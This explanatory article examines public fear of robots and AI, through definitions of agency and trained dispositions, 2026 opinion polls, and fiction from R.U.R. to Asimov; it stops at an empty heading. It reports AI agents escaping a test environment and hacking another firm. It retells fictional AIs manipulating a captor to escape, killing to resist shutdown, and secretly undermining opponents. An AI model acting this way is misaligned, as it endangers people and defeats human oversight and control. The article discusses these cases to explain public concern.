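# Public fear of dangerous robots and of machines whose dispositions their makers cannot shape

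## What exactly do people fear when they fear robots?

Fear of robots is the worry that machines able to act on their own will harm people or escape human control. The fear is older than any such machine. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a Czech play of 1920 in which artificial servants revolt and kill most of humanity, and versions of that story have appeared in novels and films ever since. More recently, people have extended the fear to chatbots and other software that has no body. People who say they fear robots can mean different things, and evidence relevant to one person's fear may not apply to another's.

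### One accident, four explanations

In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues imagine an elderly woman who lives at home with an assistance robot. The robot fetches her drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and is meant to call for help if she falls. One afternoon a neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor. The robot has not called anyone, and the paramedics find it wandering, apparently aimlessly. She recovers, and her family wants to know whether the robot caused the accident.

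The case is invented, but machines roughly like this are starting to reach people's homes. In June, ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) described one, but called a home robot that is both helpful and lifelike still mostly a pipe dream. In October, Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026) reported on a San Francisco company betting on humanoid robots for house cleaning.

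Suppose the family learns that the robot did knock the woman down. At least four stories would fit:

- The robot struck her because hurting her was what it was after.
- It was on its way to fetch her some water, she stood in the path, and it kept going.
- Someone directed it to hit her, perhaps a relative with a grudge or a stranger who had broken into its software.
- Something failed. A sensor went blind, or a joint locked.

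To the neighbour in the doorway all four look the same.

The first two stories only make sense if the robot is an agent, meaning a machine, with or without a body, that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal without being told each step. A washing machine has a purpose, but it is not an agent because the order of its steps was fixed at the factory. A robot that is told to "bring her some water" and works out which door to use is an agent. Having a goal in this sense need not involve any feeling or awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, similarly lists abilities that could make an AI system hard to control. It defines them by the system's observable outputs and their effects, and leaves open whether the system experiences anything.

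Those two stories also attribute a disposition to the robot, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, including ones that have not yet arisen. A wine glass in a shop is fragile before anyone has dropped it. In the same way, the robot may have had a disposition to push past people for months before the woman first got in its way. Disposition differs from ability. Any robot strong enough to carry shopping is strong enough to knock someone over, and most of the interesting questions are about whether it would.

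Hostility means harming people because the harm is itself the aim. Indifferent harm is harm that comes about as a means to some other goal, or as a side effect of it, with no wish to hurt. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the robot would have done if the woman had been sitting in another room. A hostile robot goes and finds her. An indifferent one fetches the water, and she never learns that she was in danger. (The test is less clean when the harm is a means. A robot that shoves her away from its power switch might well come looking for her too, but it would lose interest once she could no longer reach the switch.)

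Psychologists divide human aggression in nearly the same way. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, a study of young children, cites the distinction between hostile aggression, which is force for its own sake, and instrumental aggression, which is force used to get something. Toddlers tend toward the instrumental kind and are much more likely to tug at another child's toy than to hit someone for no apparent reason. Some researchers doubt that the distinction is very useful for adults, whose motives are usually mixed, and it may turn out to be unclear for machines as well.

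Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, uses the way people treat other animals to suggest that indifference can be as dangerous as malice. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs. Builders do not hesitate to destroy an anthill in the path of a new motorway. Hunters exterminated the sea mink without setting out to do so. According to Eden, nearly all the scientifically informed writing about the dangers of very intelligent machines concerns this kind of indifferent harm and dismisses the malevolent robot as fantasy.

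In the third story, a person intends harm and uses a machine to carry it out. This is misuse, and the machine may be working perfectly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines misuse a little more narrowly, as a user making a system do harm against its developer's intent. A manufacturer that built robots to hurt people would be misusing them in the broader sense, but not by the paper's definition.

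Malfunction is the least dramatic of the four fears and has the longest record. A robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in January 1979, probably the first such death, and Winfield and colleagues cite a count of 61 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015. They also describe a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines. In most of the robot accidents, the machine moved in a way the worker had not expected. Only about a fifth of the 25 accidents happened while the equipment was running undisturbed, and they often happened when someone stepped in to fix a fault. Investigators can explain accidents like these without attributing motives to the robot. Winfield and colleagues expect accidents to become more common as robots move out of safety cages and into homes, where the rooms are messy and the users have no training.

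The differences matter because they call for different remedies. A blind sensor needs replacing, an intruder needs locking out, and a robot with a bad goal needs a different goal. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity. Shah and colleagues also sort the dangers of AI by remedy, but their list is somewhat different. Their first two groups are misuse and "mistakes", where a system does harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Hostility and indifferent harm both fall under their third group, misalignment, where the system knowingly (in a very loose sense) causes harm that its developer did not intend.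 Their fourth group, which has no counterpart in the woman's house, is harm that arises from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault. They warn that real cases will mix the groups, since a misaligned system might, for instance, get help from a malicious person.

### Bodies and software

Engineers use "robot" for a machine that moves, so the term excludes chatbots. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions things.

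The public distinguishes less strictly between robots and artificial intelligence. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, asked people in Britain how they would describe artificial intelligence to a friend, and a quarter of the answers mentioned robots. The researchers attribute this partly to the overlap between the two fields and partly to film and fiction, which usually give an artificial mind a body. Chatbots have since changed what people associate with AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction.

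The engineers' definition of a robot would divide this subject in the wrong place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists systems for controlling robots as one type of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a variety of tasks, alongside language systems and image generators. Separately, it explains that researchers build general-purpose models with deep learning, in which a model learns from examples. The part of a home robot that determines whether it goes around the woman or runs into her may therefore have a good deal in common with a chatbot. A body does change which harms are possible, since software cannot fall on anyone, but a software agent with access to the woman's bank account could still ruin her financially. People fear both kinds of system, so "machine" from here on means either.

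### Programmed machines and trained systems

The ISO definition begins with the word "programmed". For many newer machines that word is misleading, and a simple example shows why.

In the older way of making a robot arm pick up a cup, a programmer writes down each movement: go 40 centimetres forward and 10 to the left, lower the gripper, close it to a width of 7 centimetres, lift. The arm does exactly this every time. If someone moves the cup, the gripper closes on air, and anyone who wants to know why can find the line with the coordinates and change it. Real programs can run to millions of lines, and errors in them can go unnoticed for years, but a person wrote each rule.

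A trained system is one whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numbers against data or rewards, and not from rules that a programmer wrote. To build the arm this way, engineers give it a camera and a neural network, which amounts to a very long piece of arithmetic. The brightness of each point in the camera's picture goes in, the network combines these values using a large set of adjustable numbers known as weights, and commands for the motors come out. Training then goes roughly like this:

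1. The weights start out random, so the arm flails.
2. After each attempt a small program gives a score, 1 if the cup has left the table and 0 if it has not.
3. A procedure changes the weights slightly, in whatever direction makes the movements from successful attempts more likely.
4. The arm tries again, perhaps many thousands of times.

By the end the arm can pick up cups, including cups in positions that nobody listed. The engineers chose the score and the procedure, but not the weights. Let *w* stand for all the weights together and *R*(*w*) for the average score the arm earns with them. The engineers define *R*, and the computer searches for a *w* that makes *R*(*w*) large. Usually many settings do this, and the search stops at one of them.

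Suppose the arm learned all this in an empty room. One setting of the weights would make it stop if a person's hand came between it and the cup, and another would make it shove the hand aside. Both settings earn the same score because no hand was ever there. The arm already has one disposition or the other when it leaves the laboratory, but the engineers cannot tell which from the score, and no line of code about hands exists for them to check. They can find out by putting a hand there, but only if somebody thinks to try it.

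The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which something similar happened. An AI agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Going to the coin and going to that spot had been the same behaviour throughout training, so the training results could not have shown which one the agent had learned.

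Developers build chatbots in the same general way, but on a much larger scale. They expose a model to billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights when it makes mistakes. They then refine it, in part by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they don't. Finished products usually combine trained and handwritten parts. A home robot might use a trained network to navigate and a handwritten rule to cut the motors whenever something touches its bumper.

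Training also makes it harder to say what counts as a malfunction. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) considers a robot that adapts its behaviour to the children around it. In one scenario, it fails to perceive a child with darker skin and hits the child. In another, it responds badly to an autistic child's unexpected behaviour and hits that child. Both could happen without any part being broken. If the robot had learned to recognise people from pictures that included few dark-skinned children, it could fail to perceive such a child even with every component working as it should.

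Development is uncontrolled when a machine's makers can neither fix its dispositions in advance nor fully inspect them afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to describing today's AI this way when it says that developers "cannot fully predict or control" what behaviours a model will exhibit. The word "fully" matters because developers choose the data and the rewards, test the resulting model, and train it again when they dislike its behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much control this gives them.

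### Two worries

When people say that they do not know what a robot will do, they may be voicing either of two worries.

One fear is that a robot's dispositions, whatever their origin, will lead it to harm people, either out of hostility or because they are in the way of something else it is pursuing. The woman's family has this fear if they wonder whether the robot meant to do it. Robots can also be dangerous through misuse or mechanical failure, but so can cars, and neither danger requires the machine to have turned against anyone.

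The other worry is that nobody could choose the machine's dispositions. The family might ask the manufacturer who decided how the robot would treat a person in its path, and the answer might be that no one did. The engineers set up a training process, the process produced a machine with some disposition or other towards such people, and the company sold it.

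## How many people hold this fear, and how strongly?

Opinion polls mostly cover the first fear, that a machine will act against people. In several American polls in autumn 2026, most respondents said this concerned them. Far fewer people call it likely. In surveys that list many dangers, a machine turning on humanity comes near the bottom, well behind job loss and misuse.

### The polls of autumn 2026

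Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, an unusual time to ask people about AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had disclosed that during the summer some of its AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into another firm's computers. Early in September, a researcher left Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The article mentions both events. In the poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

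On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. But the question made people choose, so someone who picked human misuse may have feared the agents almost as much.

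Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking them to judge the risk from AI and not how they felt about it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Seventeen per cent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) notes that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. That headline goes well beyond the results, because the largest group within the 63% called the risk moderate, and people can think a risk moderate without being terrified of it. Even "almost certain" is hard to interpret, since a person could be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity and still doubt that it will.

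On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Of the September questions, this one probably comes closest to the fear of a machine turning against people, because it leaves out harm that a person directs and covers harm short of human extinction.

In early October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. People who think a loss of control is unlikely may still want someone to guard against it, so wanting AI kept under human control doesn't necessarily mean being afraid of it.

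An interview in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows how much a poll's result can depend on the question. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his biggest concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. A pollster who asked him only about killer robots might have recorded him as worried about them, even though he would have named self-driving trucks if asked for his main worry.

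### When the fear is one item on a list

Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents chose the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20 possible harms from AI, then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who answered 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher as worried. Job loss led with 64%, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all worried more people than AI "going rogue". A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. Anthropic has an interest in what the public thinks of AI, but the low ranking of rogue AI does not obviously suit the company, whose chief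 executive has publicly warned of the technology's dangers.

A much smaller study produced a similar order. Travis M., in *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, describes how 403 Americans rated 16 concerns in October 2025, from 0 for "not at all concerned" to 4 for "extremely concerned". Misinformation came first, then scams, then authoritarian control, with job loss fourth. Three of the items involved machines acting without a person in charge:

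- autonomous weapons, such as armed drones that choose their own targets, came 6th;
- the gradual handing over of decisions to AI came 7th;
- superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, came 13th.

Many neighbouring items scored too close for their exact order to mean much, but the top three scored clearly higher than these three. On average, participants were at least "somewhat concerned" about every item on the list, including the low-ranked ones, except the possibility that AI itself might suffer.

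People who worried about superintelligence also tended to worry about misinformation and plagiarism. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. Some of what pollsters record as fear of rogue machines is probably a more general unease about AI.

Polls find widespread concern about job loss in almost any question format. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Gallup (2026) found 79% when it asked about the next ten. WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reported that an October poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* found 65% afraid of significant job losses and 73% who saw a high risk of AI leading to the hacking of secure systems. The hacking figure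 is hard to classify. Before the summer, most people would presumably have pictured a criminal using AI, but by October some may have had OpenAI's agents in mind.

### Why the figures differ so much

One more poll helps to explain the spread. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Put next to the others, it gives a range from about a quarter of the public to about three-quarters:

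| Source | When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | published 30 September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | Risk "significant" or "almost certain" | 37% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
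| The Decoder | November–December 2025 | Worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation (one of 20 harms) | 27% |

Much of the gap between the first figure and the fourth could come from the difference between "concerned" and "likely". If 100 people answered both questions, 27 might think extinction likely, while another 46 might put the chance at perhaps 1 in 20 but find that alarming because everyone would die. If the rest were not concerned, one pollster would report 73% and the other 27%, even though everyone had answered consistently. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" also makes concern easy to express, because respondents need only accept that the threat is possible.

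The polls in the table differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. Two polls from the spring of 2026 make a cleaner comparison. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI, and 80% said "very" or "somewhat" (Texas Scorecard, *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*, 2026). Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select all the words on a list that described their feelings about advances in AI, and only 47% selected "concerned".

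Chance cannot account for this. For two independent random samples, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1397 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 1099) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which makes the true margin somewhat larger, but the gap is 33 points. Opinion is also unlikely to have changed that much within a few weeks. The format of the question is a better explanation. A mildly uneasy person who has to choose a level of concern will probably choose "somewhat concerned". Offered YouGov's list, the same person can select "cautious", as 54% did, and leave "concerned" alone.

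Something similar probably lowered the 27% in Anthropic's survey. The scoring was generous, since a 2 out of 5 counted as worried, but respondents first had to flag the harm as one that concerned them *personally*. People generally worry less about AI's effects on themselves than on society. In the study by Travis M., 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Someone who thinks a rogue AI might destroy civilisation some day, but not soon, could reasonably not flag it as a personal concern.

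The remaining difference is that the Anthropic survey came before the summer's incident and the September resignation, and the Quinnipiac poll came after them. Questions that pollsters asked both before and after suggest that these events did little to change people's general opinion of AI. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and in September 53% did. Reuters reported that the share who saw AI's impact on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, which makes the margin on the change about 4 points, so the rise could be noise. None of these repeated questions was about agents acting on their own, and fear of that may have grown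 more.

### Concern that rarely comes first

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) did not name AI as one of their two top issues. Only 6% of all voters did. Jain's title, which says these worried voters "don't care", is too strong, because they could pick only two issues. Many may have put the cost of living or health care ahead of a danger they thought was decades away or saw no way to influence.

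Many people also want AI development paused or slowed. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and that its development should pause, against 31% who wanted it to continue. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% favoured stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% favoured slowing down. Some of this support probably comes from fear for jobs or dislike of the companies. Nearly three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

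Anger about AI may be growing faster than fear. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of Americans said they were worried about AI, and that the share who were angry about it had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

### Who is afraid, and since when

Concern about AI in general rose early in the decade and then levelled off. Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest figure, 52%, comes from 3,488 adults surveyed between 22 and 28 June 2026. Among people under 30, the share rose from 31% to 55% in five years.

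For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share of adults who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error, and the views of people who answered twice barely changed on average. Among heavy users of AI, 29% expected a negative impact, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month. This comparison cannot show whether using AI makes people less worried or less worried people are more willing to use it.

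There is less data on how the fear of AI destroying humanity has changed, but one set of polls shows it rising among liberals and not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

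Other results show a smaller partisan divide or none. Travis M. found no relation between politics and overall concern in October 2025. In the Politico poll, the shares of Harris and Trump voters who saw at least a moderate risk differed by 10 points. The divide may be recent, or supporters of the two parties may differ more in how serious they consider the risk than in whether they see one.

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. Coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about losing control of AI became more common in the later years, well before the public had chatbots to try. Newspaper articles are only indirect evidence of what readers believed.

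### Physical robots

The polls so far are about AI, and people answering them may not have had a robot in mind. Researchers at two Finnish universities asked 391 employees what fears they had about working with physical robots in the future. About two-thirds of the employees were in Britain, and most of the others were in the United States. All of them had used robots at work, including packaging, laboratory and service robots, so their answers were based at least partly on experience.

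The question took it for granted that people had fears, but 65 of the 391 said they had none. The researchers sorted the remaining answers into nine types:

- job loss and changed roles
- additional work and costs
- identity and self-development
- humanity, such as the loss of team spirit and human contact
- ethics and decision-making
- safety
- unreliability
- war and weapons
- robot takeover

Participants mentioned job loss and changed roles 165 times, and additional work and costs 33 times. One respondent was afraid of "babysitting the robot". The researchers caution against generalising from these counts, which come from volunteers on an online panel.

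Even so, the list resembles the answers about AI. Some people who have worked beside real robots fear a takeover, but this is one of several fears in that group. Concerns about safety and unreliability are largely fears of malfunction. A poll with only a general question about whether people are "afraid of robots" would not separate these fears.

In the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, the share of people with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. It was 61% in 2017, though by then the question also covered AI. People with a positive view of robots can still have some fear of them, so these figures do not measure how many Europeans were afraid.

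American figures may also overstate how worried the rest of the world is. When Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% of people said they were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Japan's supposed fondness for robots is a separate matter, which researchers usually discuss together with the country's fiction.

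### Researchers and the public

People who build AI acknowledge the danger, but they usually express it as a probability. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced greatly since. More recently, Reuters reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next decade at more than 10%, but that is one person's estimate.

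The researchers' 5% is a probability and the public's 73% is a share of people, so the gap between them does not show that ordinary people are far more frightened than experts. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance would presumably not call it likely, and so would agree with the majority of voters in The Argument's poll, but might still tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. Comparing the two groups properly would require asking both the same question, with the same choice of answers.

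Some critics object that attention to extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people headlines about AI, some about catastrophic risks, some about immediate harms and some about benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater worry.

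This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people have a fixed capacity for worry. It is weaker evidence about politics, where legislators have limited time and one subject can push another off the agenda.

Travis M. found that people given long, vivid descriptions of each danger were not reliably more concerned than people given one-sentence definitions. The difference was 0.14 points on the 0-to-4 scale, and a study of 403 people could easily miss a small effect. The result need not conflict with the headlines' effect, mainly because everyone in the study had read at least a sentence about each danger. Being reminded of a danger may raise concern even if further detail adds little.

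## Why do machines rebel in fiction?

The Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* remembered that the robots came back and killed everybody. The film also gives a reason for the killing, as most such stories do. The reasons range from revenge for bad treatment to an order that nobody had thought through. Surprisingly few of the machines are evil from the start. In several of the founding stories, the machine becomes dangerous because of how people made it or what they did to it afterwards, but people tend to leave this out when they retell the plot.

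### A maker who runs away

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein spends nearly two years building a body and bringing it to life. The creature is made of flesh, but the novel belongs with robot stories because later ones borrow so much from it. Victor has chosen the creature's features to be beautiful, but when it opens its eyes, he is so disgusted that he runs out of the room. That night it comes to his bedside, mutters something and stretches out a hand, and he flees again. The next day he finds that the creature, which has not yet hurt anyone, is gone, and he claps his hands for joy.

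Victor Frankenstein's creature lives for months beside a poor family, learns to speak by listening to them, and secretly gathers their firewood. When it shows itself, the son beats it. It pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and a man shoots it. It begins to kill only after this, starting with Victor's little brother. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells Victor, and it asks him to make it a companion.

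The order of events supports the creature's explanation. It is not hostile at first, but by the end its violence is fully hostile, since it wants Victor to suffer. Readers need not accept the whole explanation, though, because the creature is defending itself and many miserable people never kill a child.

Victor agrees to make the companion and then destroys her half-finished. One of his reasons is that he is making a being "of whose dispositions I was alike ignorant", who might turn out far worse than the first. This is very close to the worry about uncontrolled development, because Victor knows how to assemble a living body but not how to choose its character. If the creature's account of itself is right, Victor is also mistaken about the source of the danger, because much would depend on how people treated her once she was alive.

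In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015), the robot Ava lives locked in the house of her maker, who plans to shut her down and build a better model. She persuades a visiting programmer that she has feelings for him, uses him to escape, and leaves him locked inside. *Why Do We Fear The Robopocalypse?* (Korać, 2024), a study of nine science fiction films, traces her skill at manipulation to her maker's attempt to copy human character as fully as possible, including its bad traits. On that view, Ava's design enabled her to act on the motive that her captivity gave her.

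### The robots someone altered

In the English version of Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the managers of the robot factory spend much of the third act arguing about whose fault the revolt is, while the robots stand outside the garden railing. One character's theory is that the robots revolted because a scientist gave them feelings, which is how people usually summarise the play.

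The robots are artificial workers of flesh and bone. Their designer left out everything they did not need for work, including the ability to enjoy anything. Dr Gall, the head of the physiological department, confesses that three years earlier he secretly altered some of them, chiefly their "irritability", the physiological term for how readily a living thing responds to a stimulus. Helena, the general manager's wife, had asked him to give the robots souls. She hoped that if they were a little more human they would understand people and be unable to hate them, but her husband replies that "nobody can hate man more than man".

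Busman, who runs the business side, asks how many robots Gall altered. It was a few hundred, about one in every million, so Busman concludes that the alteration didn't matter. He says the company sold so many robots that they were bound to become stronger than people some day, and that it could hardly have stopped because "it's the demand that controls the output". Alquist, the builder, blames everyone in the room for putting profit and progress first. Gall has already blamed the governments of Europe for teaching robots to fight.

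Each of them has some evidence. When workers in America smashed robots, people gave the robots guns to use against the workers. Governments then bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper in the second act reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens of an occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. The robots had been killing people as part of their job for years before they set out to kill everyone.

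Gall's theory also has a problem with dates. In the first act, about seven years before he altered anything, robots already had occasional fits in which they threw down whatever they were holding, stood still and gnashed their teeth. The managers called this "Robot's Cramp" and sent the affected robots to be crushed in the stamping mill. Helena wondered whether it was a sort of revolt. If she was right, Gall strengthened a tendency the robots already had. But Busman's arithmetic does not rule out Gall's responsibility, because a few hundred robots are enough to lead a revolt. Its leader, Radius, who tells Helena "I want to be master over people," is one of the robots Gall altered, and has a better brain than the rest and free access to the library.

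Before the managers learn how bad the revolt is, they plan to remedy it by building a factory in every country and making robots of different colours and languages. They would deliberately encourage these robots to hate one another so that they never unite against humanity.

A year after the massacre, Alquist, the last human alive, asks the robots why they did it. Radius answers that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and tells Alquist to read history.

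In the 2025 film *Companion*, a robot's owner repeats Gall's experiment on a small scale and with a worse motive. The robot, Iris, is his girlfriend and believes she is human. He changes her settings so she can kill, then arranges for a rich man to attack her, planning to steal the man's money and blame the death on a faulty robot. The first killing is misuse, but when the owner tries to have Iris shut down and taken away, she fights back and eventually kills him.

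### Machines that simply get ahead

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* makes machines alarming without making either machines or people cruel. It appeared in 1863 as a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier, and Butler applied the idea of descent to machinery. He described the pocket watch, for instance, as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that people keep improving machines and giving them more power to regulate themselves, and that machines will become the superior race once this power does for them what intellect has done for human beings.

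Butler's superior machines have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice", and they keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs. They have every reason to be kind, since they need human beings to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Butler thinks people would probably be better off than they are now. But he then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine in the world, and adds that if this is impossible, the machines have already enslaved us.

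The letter is partly a joke, with a passage about the marriage of two steam engines, but it contains a fear that the other stories leave out. People lose their place at the top, and Butler expects his readers to find that intolerable even though the people in the letter are comfortable and none of them die.

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller discovers a country without machines and translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded its people to destroy them. The treatise's writer is afraid of "the extraordinary rapidity with which" machines "are becoming something very different", not of any machine that already exists. He would not put much trust in "the moral sense of any machine", though some people say that human moral influence will keep the machines in order.

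He also says that people drive the process by competing on behalf of machines, which cannot compete with each other. A manufacturer who keeps his old engines loses business to one who buys better engines, so everyone keeps improving machinery, even those who would rather stop. None of this requires a machine to want anything. In *R.U.R.*, Busman, who knows the sales figures, makes much the same argument when he talks about demand.

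In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, only the humans revolt. They destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, after a long quarrel over whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen.

### Asimov's three laws

By about 1940, Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which a robot destroys its maker. He called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. His objection was an engineer's: people put handles on knives and insulation on wires, so they would presumably build safeguards into robots as well. His own robots have three laws built into their brains, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). Slightly shortened, they are:

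1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where this would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where this would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics largely rule out a revolt, so he often drew his plots from the laws instead.

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually tell a robot named Speedy to fetch some selenium from a pool. Because Speedy was expensive, its manufacturer strengthened its Third Law, which requires it to protect itself, and something near the pool can damage it. If the order has a strength of 3 and the danger rises from 0 far from the pool to 10 at its edge, Speedy walks towards the pool until the danger exceeds 3, then backs away. It ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two are equal, while the men run short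 of time. Nothing is broken, and Speedy has not disobeyed anyone. One of the men ends the stalemate by walking out into the deadly heat, which triggers the First Law, requiring Speedy to protect him.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers at a space station briefly expose themselves to radiation as part of their work, and robots keep rushing in to rescue them. So the station gets a few robots whose First Law forbids harming humans but doesn't require protecting them from harm. An angry physicist tells one of these robots to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among 62 robots that look exactly like it.

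Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, explains why a small deletion from a robot's First Law is dangerous. The modified law no longer forbids the robot to let a person come to harm by doing nothing. The robot could drop a heavy weight above a man without this counting as injuring him, because it would know that it was fast enough to catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, it could decide not to catch it. A colleague tells Calvin that she is showing a Frankenstein complex. Her fear proves justified in this story when she finally identifies the robot and it tries to attack her.

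A third story, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), comes close to Butler. Great computers manage the world economy under the First Law, which they have come to apply to humanity as a whole. They arrange small setbacks for people who oppose them, since losing the computers would harm everyone. Calvin approves, but the head of the world government is horrified at first.

Asimov's laws reply to *Frankenstein* by showing that a writer can imagine robots with no wish to rebel. They are less reassuring as a safeguard, because Asimov kept finding situations that the people who wrote the rules had missed. He also gave his engineers the great advantage of being able to put a law directly into a robot's brain and know that it is there.

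### Obedient killers

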